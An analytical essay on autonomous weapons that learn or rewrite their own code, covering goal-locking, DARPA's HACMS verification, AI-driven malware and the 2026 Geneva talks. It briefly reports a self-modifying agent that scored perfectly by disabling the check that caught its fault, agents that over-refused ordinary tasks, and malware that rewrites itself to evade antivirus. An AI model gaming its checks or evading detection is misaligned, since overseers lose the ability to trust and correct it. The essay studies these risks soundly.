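Roff's fear of obedience applies to every weapon now in service. A torpedo will run at a hospital ship if its crew aims it there, and a fixed-rule munition will attack whatever is on its target list. But soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. An American court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering villagers at My Lai, although he said he had been following orders.

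Learning adds to the problem of refusal only if people have first built a machine that can refuse. Roff thinks we would want a fairly intelligent machine to have that ability, but fears it would learn to set the ability aside because obeying is the expedient way to its goal. The experiments give her worry some support, but the cause in Zhao's study was that the agents had filled their memories with examples of carrying out tasks, rather than that obeying was expedient.

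The obvious remedy gives her more reason for her other fear, that the weapon will refuse orders. When Zhao and colleagues let agents also store memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents obeyed fewer harmful instructions but completed fewer ordinary tasks, because they refused too often. Designers of a frozen weapon face the same trade-off, but they can choose a balance, test it and tell the commander what it is. A weapon that learns in the field can change that balance after everyone has agreed to it.

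Departing from an assigned goal can be the right thing to do. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where they instructed the agent to put insured patients first even though patients in critical condition might die waiting. If the agent gave in to the pressure and treated the sickest first, their scale counted this as drifting from its goal. The scale is a sound measure of obedience, but whether obedience is good depends on the instructions, and most people would want a doctor to treat the sickest first.

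### Mutiny, malfunction or neither

Mutiny is the wrong word for a munition's behaviour, however inconvenient that behaviour is. Mutineers know their orders, owe obedience and reject their commander's authority, and a munition does none of these things.

Whether a refusal is a malfunction depends on its cause. Suppose the field-learning munition circles over a real radar truck until its fuel runs out, because updates have lowered the truck's score to 0.85. That is a malfunction, even if every component worked as its makers intended. If the munition turns back because the coordinates are on a list of protected sites, it is working properly. The lawyers who drew up the list decided to rule out strikes on those sites, and the munition blocks the commander's strike much as a safety catch would.

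Planning software that gives reasons is harder to classify. Suppose it declines to assign a munition to a target and reports that the building is a hospital. Philosophers could argue for years about whether it has objected as a soldier would, but an officer can check within minutes whether the building is a hospital. If it is, the strike should stop, regardless of what produced the warning. The software could also be right by accident, if it had drifted toward refusing every target. A soldier who refuses to shell a hospital deserves credit for recognising it, but one lucky refusal is no reason to trust the software more.

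There must also be a rule for who can overrule the machine. If the commander alone can do it, a refusal will alert him to a mistaken order but won't stop him from deliberately committing a crime. If nobody can, a ship's defence gun whose goals have drifted could refuse to fire and leave the crew helpless under attack. Requiring a second officer from outside the commander's unit to agree would reduce both dangers on a planned strike, but there is no time for that when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship.

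### Locking the goal

Engineers can reply to Roff that they need only put the goals where the machine can't alter them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes a way to do this, with goals arranged in five layers from highest to lowest: safety rules that never change, the founding mission, the owner's goal, improvements the machine sets for itself, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but never override it. The machine may adopt a new sub-goal by itself only if the sub-goal stays within the approved limits, adds no permissions, has a measurable result, is limited in time or budget, and can be undone.

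A munition built this way could decide to search the northern road first, but not to cross the river that marks the edge of its area. Its sub-goals could change throughout the day while its goal stayed the same. Liang and colleagues did something similar with coding agents. Before each of 15 rounds of self-improvement, they restored each agent's values and safety rules to the original wording, so only the code and notes carried over.

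This is a good answer to the step from sub-goals to goals, but it works only if the designers wrote down the right goal. If they still define success as silencing a signal, the lock will preserve the mistake that sent munitions into television vans. The model must also learn the goal as written, and the munition that targets generators did not.

Locking part of the machine may also not be enough to control what it does. In Zhao's experiments, new memories changed the models' behavior even though the models themselves stayed frozen. Liang and colleagues found that agents with the same tasks and scoring wrote different programs depending on the short statement of values they were given, and those told to prefer bold changes outscored those told to be cautious. When the researchers let agents revise these statements, the differences in performance narrowed, so some of the designers' influence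 was lost.

Finally, the part that changes must not be able to access the lock. This is easy to arrange when that part is a recogniser's weights, but harder when it is a program that can rewrite its own method of improvement, because, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out, people must then recheck any guarantee they established for the old method.

Even a perfect lock on a weapon's goals would have a drawback. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold firmly to their goals may be harder to correct, so the owners would need a way to change the goal that the machine could not use. A lock also would not address Roff's fear of obedience. If an officer set a locked munition to hunt ambulances, it would hunt them on every sortie.

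## Does it matter that a weapon writes its own code?

In her OxPol essay, Roff bases her fear of "perfect self-generating code" on one DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). HACMS did generate code automatically, but engineers ran the tools on the ground before the aircraft flew, and the tools worked from descriptions people had written.

### A helicopter under attack

Hackers often break into vehicles through programming mistakes, such as a routine that writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. DARPA wanted software without such mistakes. According to its programme page, *HACMS*, it aimed to generate code semi-automatically from a formal specification, along with a proof that a computer could check.

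A formal specification describes what a program must do, in mathematical language with no room for interpretation. Let $P$ be the program, $x$ a situation it might face, $A$ the assumptions about that situation, and $S$ the specification. The proof must establish that

$$\text{for every } x:\quad A(x) \Rightarrow S(x, P(x))$$

A proof shows that the program does what the specification requires whenever the assumptions hold, including in situations that tests would miss because nobody thought of them.

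*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the engineers began with a small four-rotor drone. A red team of professional hackers had six weeks with the drone and all its source code. They connected to it in flight, sent it a command to stop accepting its operator's instructions, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The engineers then rewrote much of the drone's software in Ivory, a language deliberately limited to rule out many common mistakes. A separate tool generated the code that connected the drone's tasks. The engineers proved, among other things, that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks, again with full knowledge of the design, and could not get in.

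The next test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Engineers split its mission computer into sealed compartments and gave the red team complete control of the one that ran the camera, but the team could not break out of it. A case study also titled DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team tried again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard, and failed again. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

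DARPA is reporting its own success, and the tests were limited because the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and concentrated on remote attacks. Even so, the hackers started with every document and a compartment of their own, which is more than most enemies would have. Code produced this way is more predictable than code written by hand, so HACMS is a poor example for an argument about unpredictable machines.

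### What the proof leaves out

Fisher and colleagues warn that a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions a processor can run. A few were in CompCert, a compiler that came with a proof of correctness, but these were in a part the proof did not cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. Regehr's team used about six years of computer time to test CompCert, and in its proven core they found no errors of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

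For a weapon, the specification is a bigger problem than the assumptions. Engineers can state precisely that a drone must ignore messages without a valid key, or must never leave a certain area. (HACMS later added a boundary of this kind, which overrode the drone's other behaviour even if hackers had got in.) But engineers cannot specify what a radar truck looks like, so a munition with flawless code could still dive on television vans.

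Roff also expected the generated code to be invulnerable to "spoofing". The code was very good at rejecting forged commands, but it would not help against a decoy truck, which sends no commands.

Proofs also took a lot of work. seL4, the core of the operating system that kept the compartments apart, has about 10,000 lines of code. Its makers took two person-years to design and write it and 11 more to prove it correct. AI that can write proofs has presumably reduced that work since, but somebody still has to decide what to prove.

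Quicker checks prove less about the code. Fisher and colleagues mention a tool at Facebook that examined each proposed change in under ten minutes but ruled out only two kinds of error. If a munition ran such a tool on its own new routines, the tool could show that a routine would not crash, but not whether it would attack an ambulance.

### Compilers have always done this

Compilers have written code since the 1950s, and nobody thinks a missile is morally worse because a compiler produced the instructions it runs. If it were wrong in itself for a machine to write a weapon's code, almost every weapon with a computer in it would be morally objectionable.

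A compiler's output should do exactly what the programmer's code says, and any departure is a bug. A request to a language model for a routine that finds radar trucks faster specifies far less. Thousands of programs would fit that request, and the model might produce one that skips the check on a vehicle's shape. The moral question is therefore how much is left to the machine, and whether anyone reviews the result before it can hurt somebody.

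| Kind of code | How it comes about | Check before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | A tool translates a specification that people wrote | A computer checks the proof, and people chose what to prove |
| Drafted | An AI model writes it in response to a request | A person reviews and approves it |
| Improvised | An AI model writes it while the system is operating | No person reviews it |

HACMS produced derived code, much as a compiler does. Derived and drafted code don't need to change after a weapon enters service, so only improvised code makes a weapon self-rewriting.

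### Code that a person approves

The US Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) sets rules for AI-generated code in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that has applied since 8 September. The instruction classes such code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. It also requires teams to record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

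Developers remain "fully accountable" for code an AI model writes, and people could face consequences if things go wrong (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Holding developers accountable is fairer than making a minister answer for whatever a changing weapon does, because a developer can read the code and reject it. It is less fair if the developer has an hour to approve a week's worth of code.

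The same instruction strongly emphasizes speed. It tells teams to automate as much as they can, delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, and test continuously instead of treating testing as a final gate. Human approval is such a gate, so requiring it will sometimes conflict with the aim of speed.

A lot also depends on which code changes count as critical to safety. Removing the munition's shape check obviously would. A change to the routine that decides which road to search first could too, even if it looks minor, because that routine determines which vehicles the munition encounters.

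The rules are for software teams, but on a plain reading they would also bar a munition from writing and running a new targeting routine in flight, because no person would have approved that safety-critical change. However, the instruction exempts software funded as research or prototyping until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and officials can request exceptions.

### Malware that asks for instructions

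Some malicious software already runs code improvised during an attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LAMEHUG, a program that queried a language model for the commands it needed and ran whatever the model returned. Markovic's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes it as the earliest known malware with AI built in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28, hackers backed by the Russian government, who used it against Ukraine to collect documents. It was the first malware Google's researchers had seen query a language model in a live operation.

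They had also found a program, PROMPTFLUX, that comes closer to what Roff imagined. Its makers wanted a language model to keep rewriting it, every hour in one variant, so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It was still experimental and could not yet break into anything. The rewriting was also a disguise, since each rewrite was meant to do the same job as the last.

Later cases are more ambitious, though not all of them write code:

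- In February 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* reported that some malware was requesting source code from Google's Gemini model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed attackers achieve anything that changed the overall threat.
- In May Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET had identified first. It infects Android phones and has a model interpret what is on the screen and choose the next action.
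- In June Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reported on a laboratory prototype that learns as it spreads from one computer to another. Its makers say it could help people prepare for such threats, and Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, found that not all experts see cause for panic.
- In September researchers at the technology company Cisco described CLOSEDQUORUM, which lets four commercial AI models vote on what it does next, with no human operator.

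LAMEHUG was less constrained than CLOSEDQUORUM, even though CLOSEDQUORUM sounds the most autonomous. Nobody had written LAMEHUG's commands in advance, whereas the models in CLOSEDQUORUM, according to Markovic, can only choose from a fixed list of options.

Whether any of these is a weapon is debatable. Buchan explains that some states count software as a weapon if it stops networks from working, or deletes or alters data. LAMEHUG copied documents, which is spying. Its use is good evidence that a state will run machine-written code in wartime without checking it first, but weaker evidence that a state would do so in a weapon that carries explosives. If a spying program runs a bad command, the spies usually risk nothing worse than a failed theft.

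Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, contrasts with weapons that write their own code. It damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Buchan cites it as an early example of AI-enabled software that attacks autonomously, but it did not learn, and people wrote all its code. It spread to computers in many countries but left their machinery alone, because its programmers had designed it to interfere only with equipment set up in a particular way. Analysts who took a copy apart could work out what the same version would do anywhere else.

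An analyst who takes LAMEHUG apart finds the requests it sends to a language model. The model writes the commands in response, and they may differ each time. If the company that runs the model updates it, a program like this could even start behaving differently without its developers doing anything.

### Code can be read

Matthias put programs produced by genetic methods at the far end of his scale because no person writes them. But people can still read them. If the self-rewriting munition deletes its shape check, an engineer who compares the old and new programs will see almost at once that the routine is missing. If the field-learning munition stops taking shape into account, the engineer has two lists of ten million weights to compare and will learn very little from them.

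A weapon that rewrites its code is easier to investigate than one that only adjusts its weights, because people can read code. But this helps only if the munition transmits its new program before it explodes and someone reads it. AI models also write code faster than people can review it, and if the new routine uses another learned model to make the difficult decisions, reading the routine won't explain them.

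Engineers could use the readability of code to keep a self-rewriting weapon within limits. They might let it write new routines only in a restricted language such as Ivory, and run a routine only with a proof that the shape check was still in place. The program $P$ could then change during a mission while the specification $S$ stayed as people had written it. This would make the weapon more predictable than one whose weights change freely. The proof checker would have to be somewhere the weapon could not alter, since a self-modifying research agent has already got a perfect score by disabling the check that detected its fault. The weapon could also still decide whatever the specification left out.

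### Locked against whom?

The quadcopter tests ease the worry that a "virtually unhackable" weapon would shut out its owner as well as the enemy. The insecure drone shut out its owner when hackers commanded it to. For the secured drone, Fisher and colleagues report a proof that the motor controller would eventually act on any properly formed message with valid credentials that reached it, so the same software that kept intruders out also ensured that the drone would respond to its operator.

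That guarantee covers only messages that arrive, and an enemy can jam a radio. It also ensures only that the munition responds "eventually", and a recall order is useless if the munition acts on it after the dive. A commander would need a proven deadline for the response, and a rule for what the munition does when it loses contact, such as flying to an empty field and disarming itself.

The US DoD directive on autonomous weapons requires both safeguards against tampering and controls that people can use. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to break it off or get more input from an operator.

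There is still a trade-off between keeping strangers out and ensuring that somebody can always take control. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the quadcopter's manufacturer left it open because it cared more about the second. If the owner of a secure weapon loses the keys, they lose control of it, and a thief who steals the keys gains full control. Armies have long had the same problem with locked safes and coded radios, and it does not depend on whether a weapon learns or who wrote its code.

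PROMPTSPY is a nastier example because it prevents the phone's owner from uninstalling it. But people designed that resistance in advance, and the criminals who run PROMPTSPY still control it. A weapon could shut out its own commander only if the part that checks credentials had a mistake in it, or if the weapon could rewrite that part. Self-rewriting therefore adds a danger, and the remedy is to put the credential check where the weapon can't change it.

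Sometimes a weapon's owner should be unable to remove its limits. In the last HACMS tests, the helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone even after a disloyal maintenance worker had loaded malicious software. A boundary that a corrupt insider can't remove would also protect a village from a corrupt officer, as long as someone other than the officer had set it.

### One flaw, many copies

Copying a missile's software costs almost nothing, unlike building another missile, so a flaw can be in thousands of machines before anyone notices it. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep while a reporter was driving it on a highway, and the manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles. Fisher and colleagues focused on remote attacks because one attacker could reach many machines at once over a wide area.

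DoW makes reuse of code across the Pentagon the default. This saves money and lets one repair benefit many systems, but a mistake in shared code could also affect many of them. The instruction requires an inventory of the components in each piece of software, so officials should at least be able to find out which weapons share a faulty one.

Designs spread too, as Roff warned. She cited a RAND Corporation estimate that every country would have armed drones within 20 years. Malware gives a rough idea of how fast designs can spread. Markovic reports that a trick for evading AI-based security tools, which investigators traced to a named instructor, turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. Protective software spreads as easily. The engineers who secured the quadcopter published its code for anyone to use. A thief who copies a targeting program still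 needs a weapon, but small drones are cheap, and software may be the hardest part to make.

All of this is also true of software that never changes. A stolen copy of the frozen munition's model would be as useful to a militia as a copy of one that was still learning, and perhaps more useful, because its behaviour would be better known.

Self-rewriting could even slow the spread of a flaw. If fifty munitions each rewrote their own code without sharing the results, they would end up with fifty different programs, and an enemy who found a way into one might not get into the rest. But repairs would be harder for the same reason. The Jeep recall was possible because the manufacturer knew what software its cars were running. The owner of the fifty munitions would have to find out what code every one was running before fixing any.

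## How do governments treat learning in weapons?

Few official texts on autonomous weapons mention learning, and they treat it in different ways. China lists it as one of the characteristics of weapons that it says states should ban. The United States says a weapon needs retesting after changes such as learning. The ICRC thinks learning may make a weapon unlawful under existing law. In Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, delegates argued in 2026 over a clause that would limit how far a weapon may change its own mission.

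### China's five marks

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It defines an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable and indiscriminate, and that evolves beyond human expectations. The paper suggests a treaty against weapons "with all of the five characteristics", modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers.

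Hardly any weapon would have all five. An army has little use for a machine it cannot stop that kills whoever it finds, including the army's own soldiers. Such a weapon would also break the rule of distinction, whether or not it learned. The field-learning munition would fall outside the ban even if nobody could recall it, because it targets radars rather than attacking indiscriminately.

Requiring evolution makes the ban in China's proposal narrower still. A machine that follows fixed rules, shoots at anything warm and cannot be switched off has the first four marks, but the proposed treaty would not cover it because it never learns. Learning alone would not be enough for a ban either, because the other four marks are also required.

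Some weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. China says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. A munition that learns, attacks only radars and can't be recalled doesn't meet that requirement, but it isn't unacceptable either, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately.

In the paper, China defends the narrow category by arguing that a broad definition would cause more disagreement and make any result less likely, because much of the technology also has civilian uses. It also argues that autonomy in one part of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. China wants each country to choose its own measures for everything outside the ban.

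This argument has some merit, because a narrow treaty that the major powers sign may do more good than a broad one they ignore. But a ban on a weapon nobody wants doesn't require its signatories to give anything up. China also encourages states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. States would need these because, under the current wording, a designer who expected the weapon to learn surprising things could argue that nothing it learned had exceeded expectations.

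### The American rule on retesting

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to be tested and evaluated again after any change to its operating state, for example because of machine learning. Testers must check that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This rule is separate from the directive's requirement that senior officials review a substantially changed weapon.

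The rule applies whatever caused the change. The directive treats learning, like an engineer's patch, as one way a weapon can become different from the one that passed its tests. This supports the view that learning weapons extend an old problem.

In practice, though, the rule is much harder to meet for a weapon that learns in the field, because its updates take effect before anyone can test them. The directive doesn't ban such learning, but on a strict reading of the rule, the weapon could not fly unless someone switched the learning off.

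"Operating state" might also be read more loosely, as a mode such as searching, tracking or attacking. An update that raises the score the munition gives television vans doesn't change those modes, so a programme manager who wanted to save time could argue that the operating state hadn't changed.

National Defense University's *Controlling Command* describes the directive as current policy, but says that the pace of AI development raises doubts about whether such frameworks are adequate. The directive is also the department's own policy, so the department can easily change it. The June memorandum allowed 90 days for updating it, and that period ended on 3 September 2026. A revision that exempted learning within approved limits would remove the main written obstacle to American weapons that learn in the field.

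An act of Congress would be harder to undo. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, dates from 8 June, three days after the memorandum. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### The Red Cross and blind firing

Under existing law, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that users cannot direct a weapon if they cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and it calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". The concern is greater if machine learning can change how the weapon functions after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then use force in ways its user did not foresee.

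Whether a weapon changes during an attack depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC treats an attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, and points out that several rules on mines likewise apply from the moment a soldier lays one. By that definition, a munition that learns between activation and its dive changes during an attack. But if the munitions that drifted toward an ambulance over forty sorties had updated their weights only between sorties, none would have changed during an attack, even though by the end the commander could not have predicted what they would hit. The ICRC's general test of whether the user can predict the weapon's effects covers that case, but its more specific worry about change during an attack does not.

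The general test also applies to some weapons that never change. The ICRC uses it for any weapon that works in opaque ways, which can include a frozen model because nobody can interpret its weights. Good test results make a frozen weapon more predictable, so it is more likely to pass the general test. But the ICRC wants a treaty to ban any weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whatever the reason.

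In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the Geneva talks' draft essential. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Neither proposal concerns learning. The ICRC's example of a riskier target is a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A fixed-rule weapon could strike that bus while civilians were using it just as easily as a learning one could.

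The second addition would only partly reduce the danger from learning. A commander who launched the field-learning munition against military radars would be obeying the rule at launch, but the munition could still learn to mistake television vans for radars.

### One clause in the Geneva draft

The Group of Governmental Experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2024 to 2026 the group drafted elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), its draft of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This description doesn't mention learning and would cover all four versions of the munition.

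Learning appears once, in a list of measures for keeping weapons under human judgement and control. Under that measure, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "including" makes learning one example of how a weapon might do this, much as in the American directive. A route planner with fixed rules that extended its own search area would also break this rule.

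The draft does not define "mission parameters". The most natural candidates are the limits it elsewhere calls on states to set on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. If the clause refers to these limits, a munition that gradually comes to mistake television vans for radar trucks does not violate it, because its assigned targets are still radar trucks and its area and time limit have not changed.

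The wording in a later draft may have been better. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the measure as an assurance that only a human can change the system's "target and mission parameters". That would cover the vans if target parameters include the model that recognises the target, but not if they mean only the name of the target in the orders.

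A separate provision in the December draft addresses the problem more directly by asking states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This would cover learned changes in how a weapon recognizes targets, but only if someone noticed them and judged them significant.

At a consultation in January 2026, a few participants raised concerns about the machine-learning language and the word "significantly", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A few also noted that AI systems are continuously updated, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification. The request is sensible even for weapons that don't learn in use, since an operator who trained on last month's model may misjudge what this month's will do.

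### Who may approve a change?

By the time the group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, the chair had proposed that a weapon's mission parameters could be substantially modified only if a human executed or authorised the change. The automatic transcript of one afternoon, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records five delegations disagreeing, without mentioning machine learning, about who has to approve a change under that rule and when.

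The United Arab Emirates supported the wording against weapons changing their own missions, while the United States called it problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective". China feared that it would require constant human control and leave no room for people to give the weapon reliable authorisation. This objection is compatible with China's earlier position, which named evolution as a mark of an unacceptable weapon but did not propose banning a weapon merely for evolving.

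Israel offered the most developed alternative. It wanted the clause to rule out only modifications that would violate the law of war. It argued that a system may lawfully update itself without human involvement at the time, within limits that people have set beforehand. This is the best case for allowing some learning in the field, and it resembles proving in advance that every permitted update is safe. But Israel's wording doesn't require such proof. It would forbid a munition from learning to attack vans, but people might not discover the violation until the munition had hit one.

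Belgium thought the clause was too weak because it accepted approval from any human. An employee of the manufacturer, for example, could approve a weapon's proposed change from far away. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system. Its worry is reasonable, since the employee may know nothing about the battle. But an operator asked to accept new weights may have no idea what they do, whereas the manufacturer can at least test them. Sound approval would require knowledge of both the battle and the weights.

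Delegates also disagreed about how big a change should count. According to a United Nations transcript from later in the session, Britain argued for reviewing modifications with a "material" impact, because legal reviewers are more familiar with that standard. Ukraine, whose drone makers often retrain their models, defended a separate rule on reviewing modified weapons as an important safeguard. On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the text because, according to the United Nations record, the old word was unhelpfully ambiguous. The new word may be clearer to lawyers, but it doesn't settle how to treat forty small updates that are material only when added together.

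### What the experts adopted

The clause on mission parameters was still in place in the last hours of the talks. In a statement that the United Nations recorded on 4 September, Türkiye said it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. It also said the report created no new legal obligations.

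Türkiye's reading is reasonable for navigation, since a munition that flies around a hill is still carrying out the mission its commander approved. It is harder to say what counts as authorising a change. If a commander can authorise all future learning at launch, the clause allows nearly everything a field-learning weapon might do. If a person must authorise each material change, the weapon has to stop and wait for approval, which makes it effectively a frozen weapon whose updates are approved quickly.

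The experts officially adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, though the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped design and development, and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames a handful of governments, including those of Russia and the United States, for demanding changes to provisions that had broad support.

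These deletions affect all autonomous weapons, but they matter most for those that learn. A weapon becomes less predictable when it keeps changing, and in its August paper the ICRC had asked the group to keep the predictability requirement. Design and development matter because designers choose what counts as success for the weapon and how much its weights may change, and those choices are already in the software when a commander launches it.

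The report did not drop the subject entirely. The chair told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the report's measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. An article from the Lieber Institute argues that the report does little more than repeat existing law. That seems right for most of the report, but the clause on mission parameters is more specific than anything in the existing law of war. If Türkiye is right about the clause's legal effect, however, it binds no state.

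### Two more years

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, supporters of a treaty failed to win a mandate to negotiate one. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. States will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted.

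The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Earlier in the talks, it had consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. In September it had told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes.

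Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the questions the experts had left open. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the compromise as a significant step forward, since the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty unattainable. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

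Both sides argued mainly about autonomous weapons in general rather than about learning. Russia claims that existing law is enough for every autonomous weapon, whatever its software. The states that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions, an objection that also applies to munitions that follow fixed rules. Learning strengthens these states' case in one respect. A commander can assess whether a strike by a weapon that stays the same would be lawful, but existing law doesn't specify who must approve a change the weapon makes to itself after that assessment.

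The experts could settle that point by 2028 if they said whether one general permission at launch is enough, and whether "mission parameters" include the model that recognises targets. Agreement will be difficult because any member can block consensus, and China, Israel and the United States have already objected to a much vaguer version of the rule.
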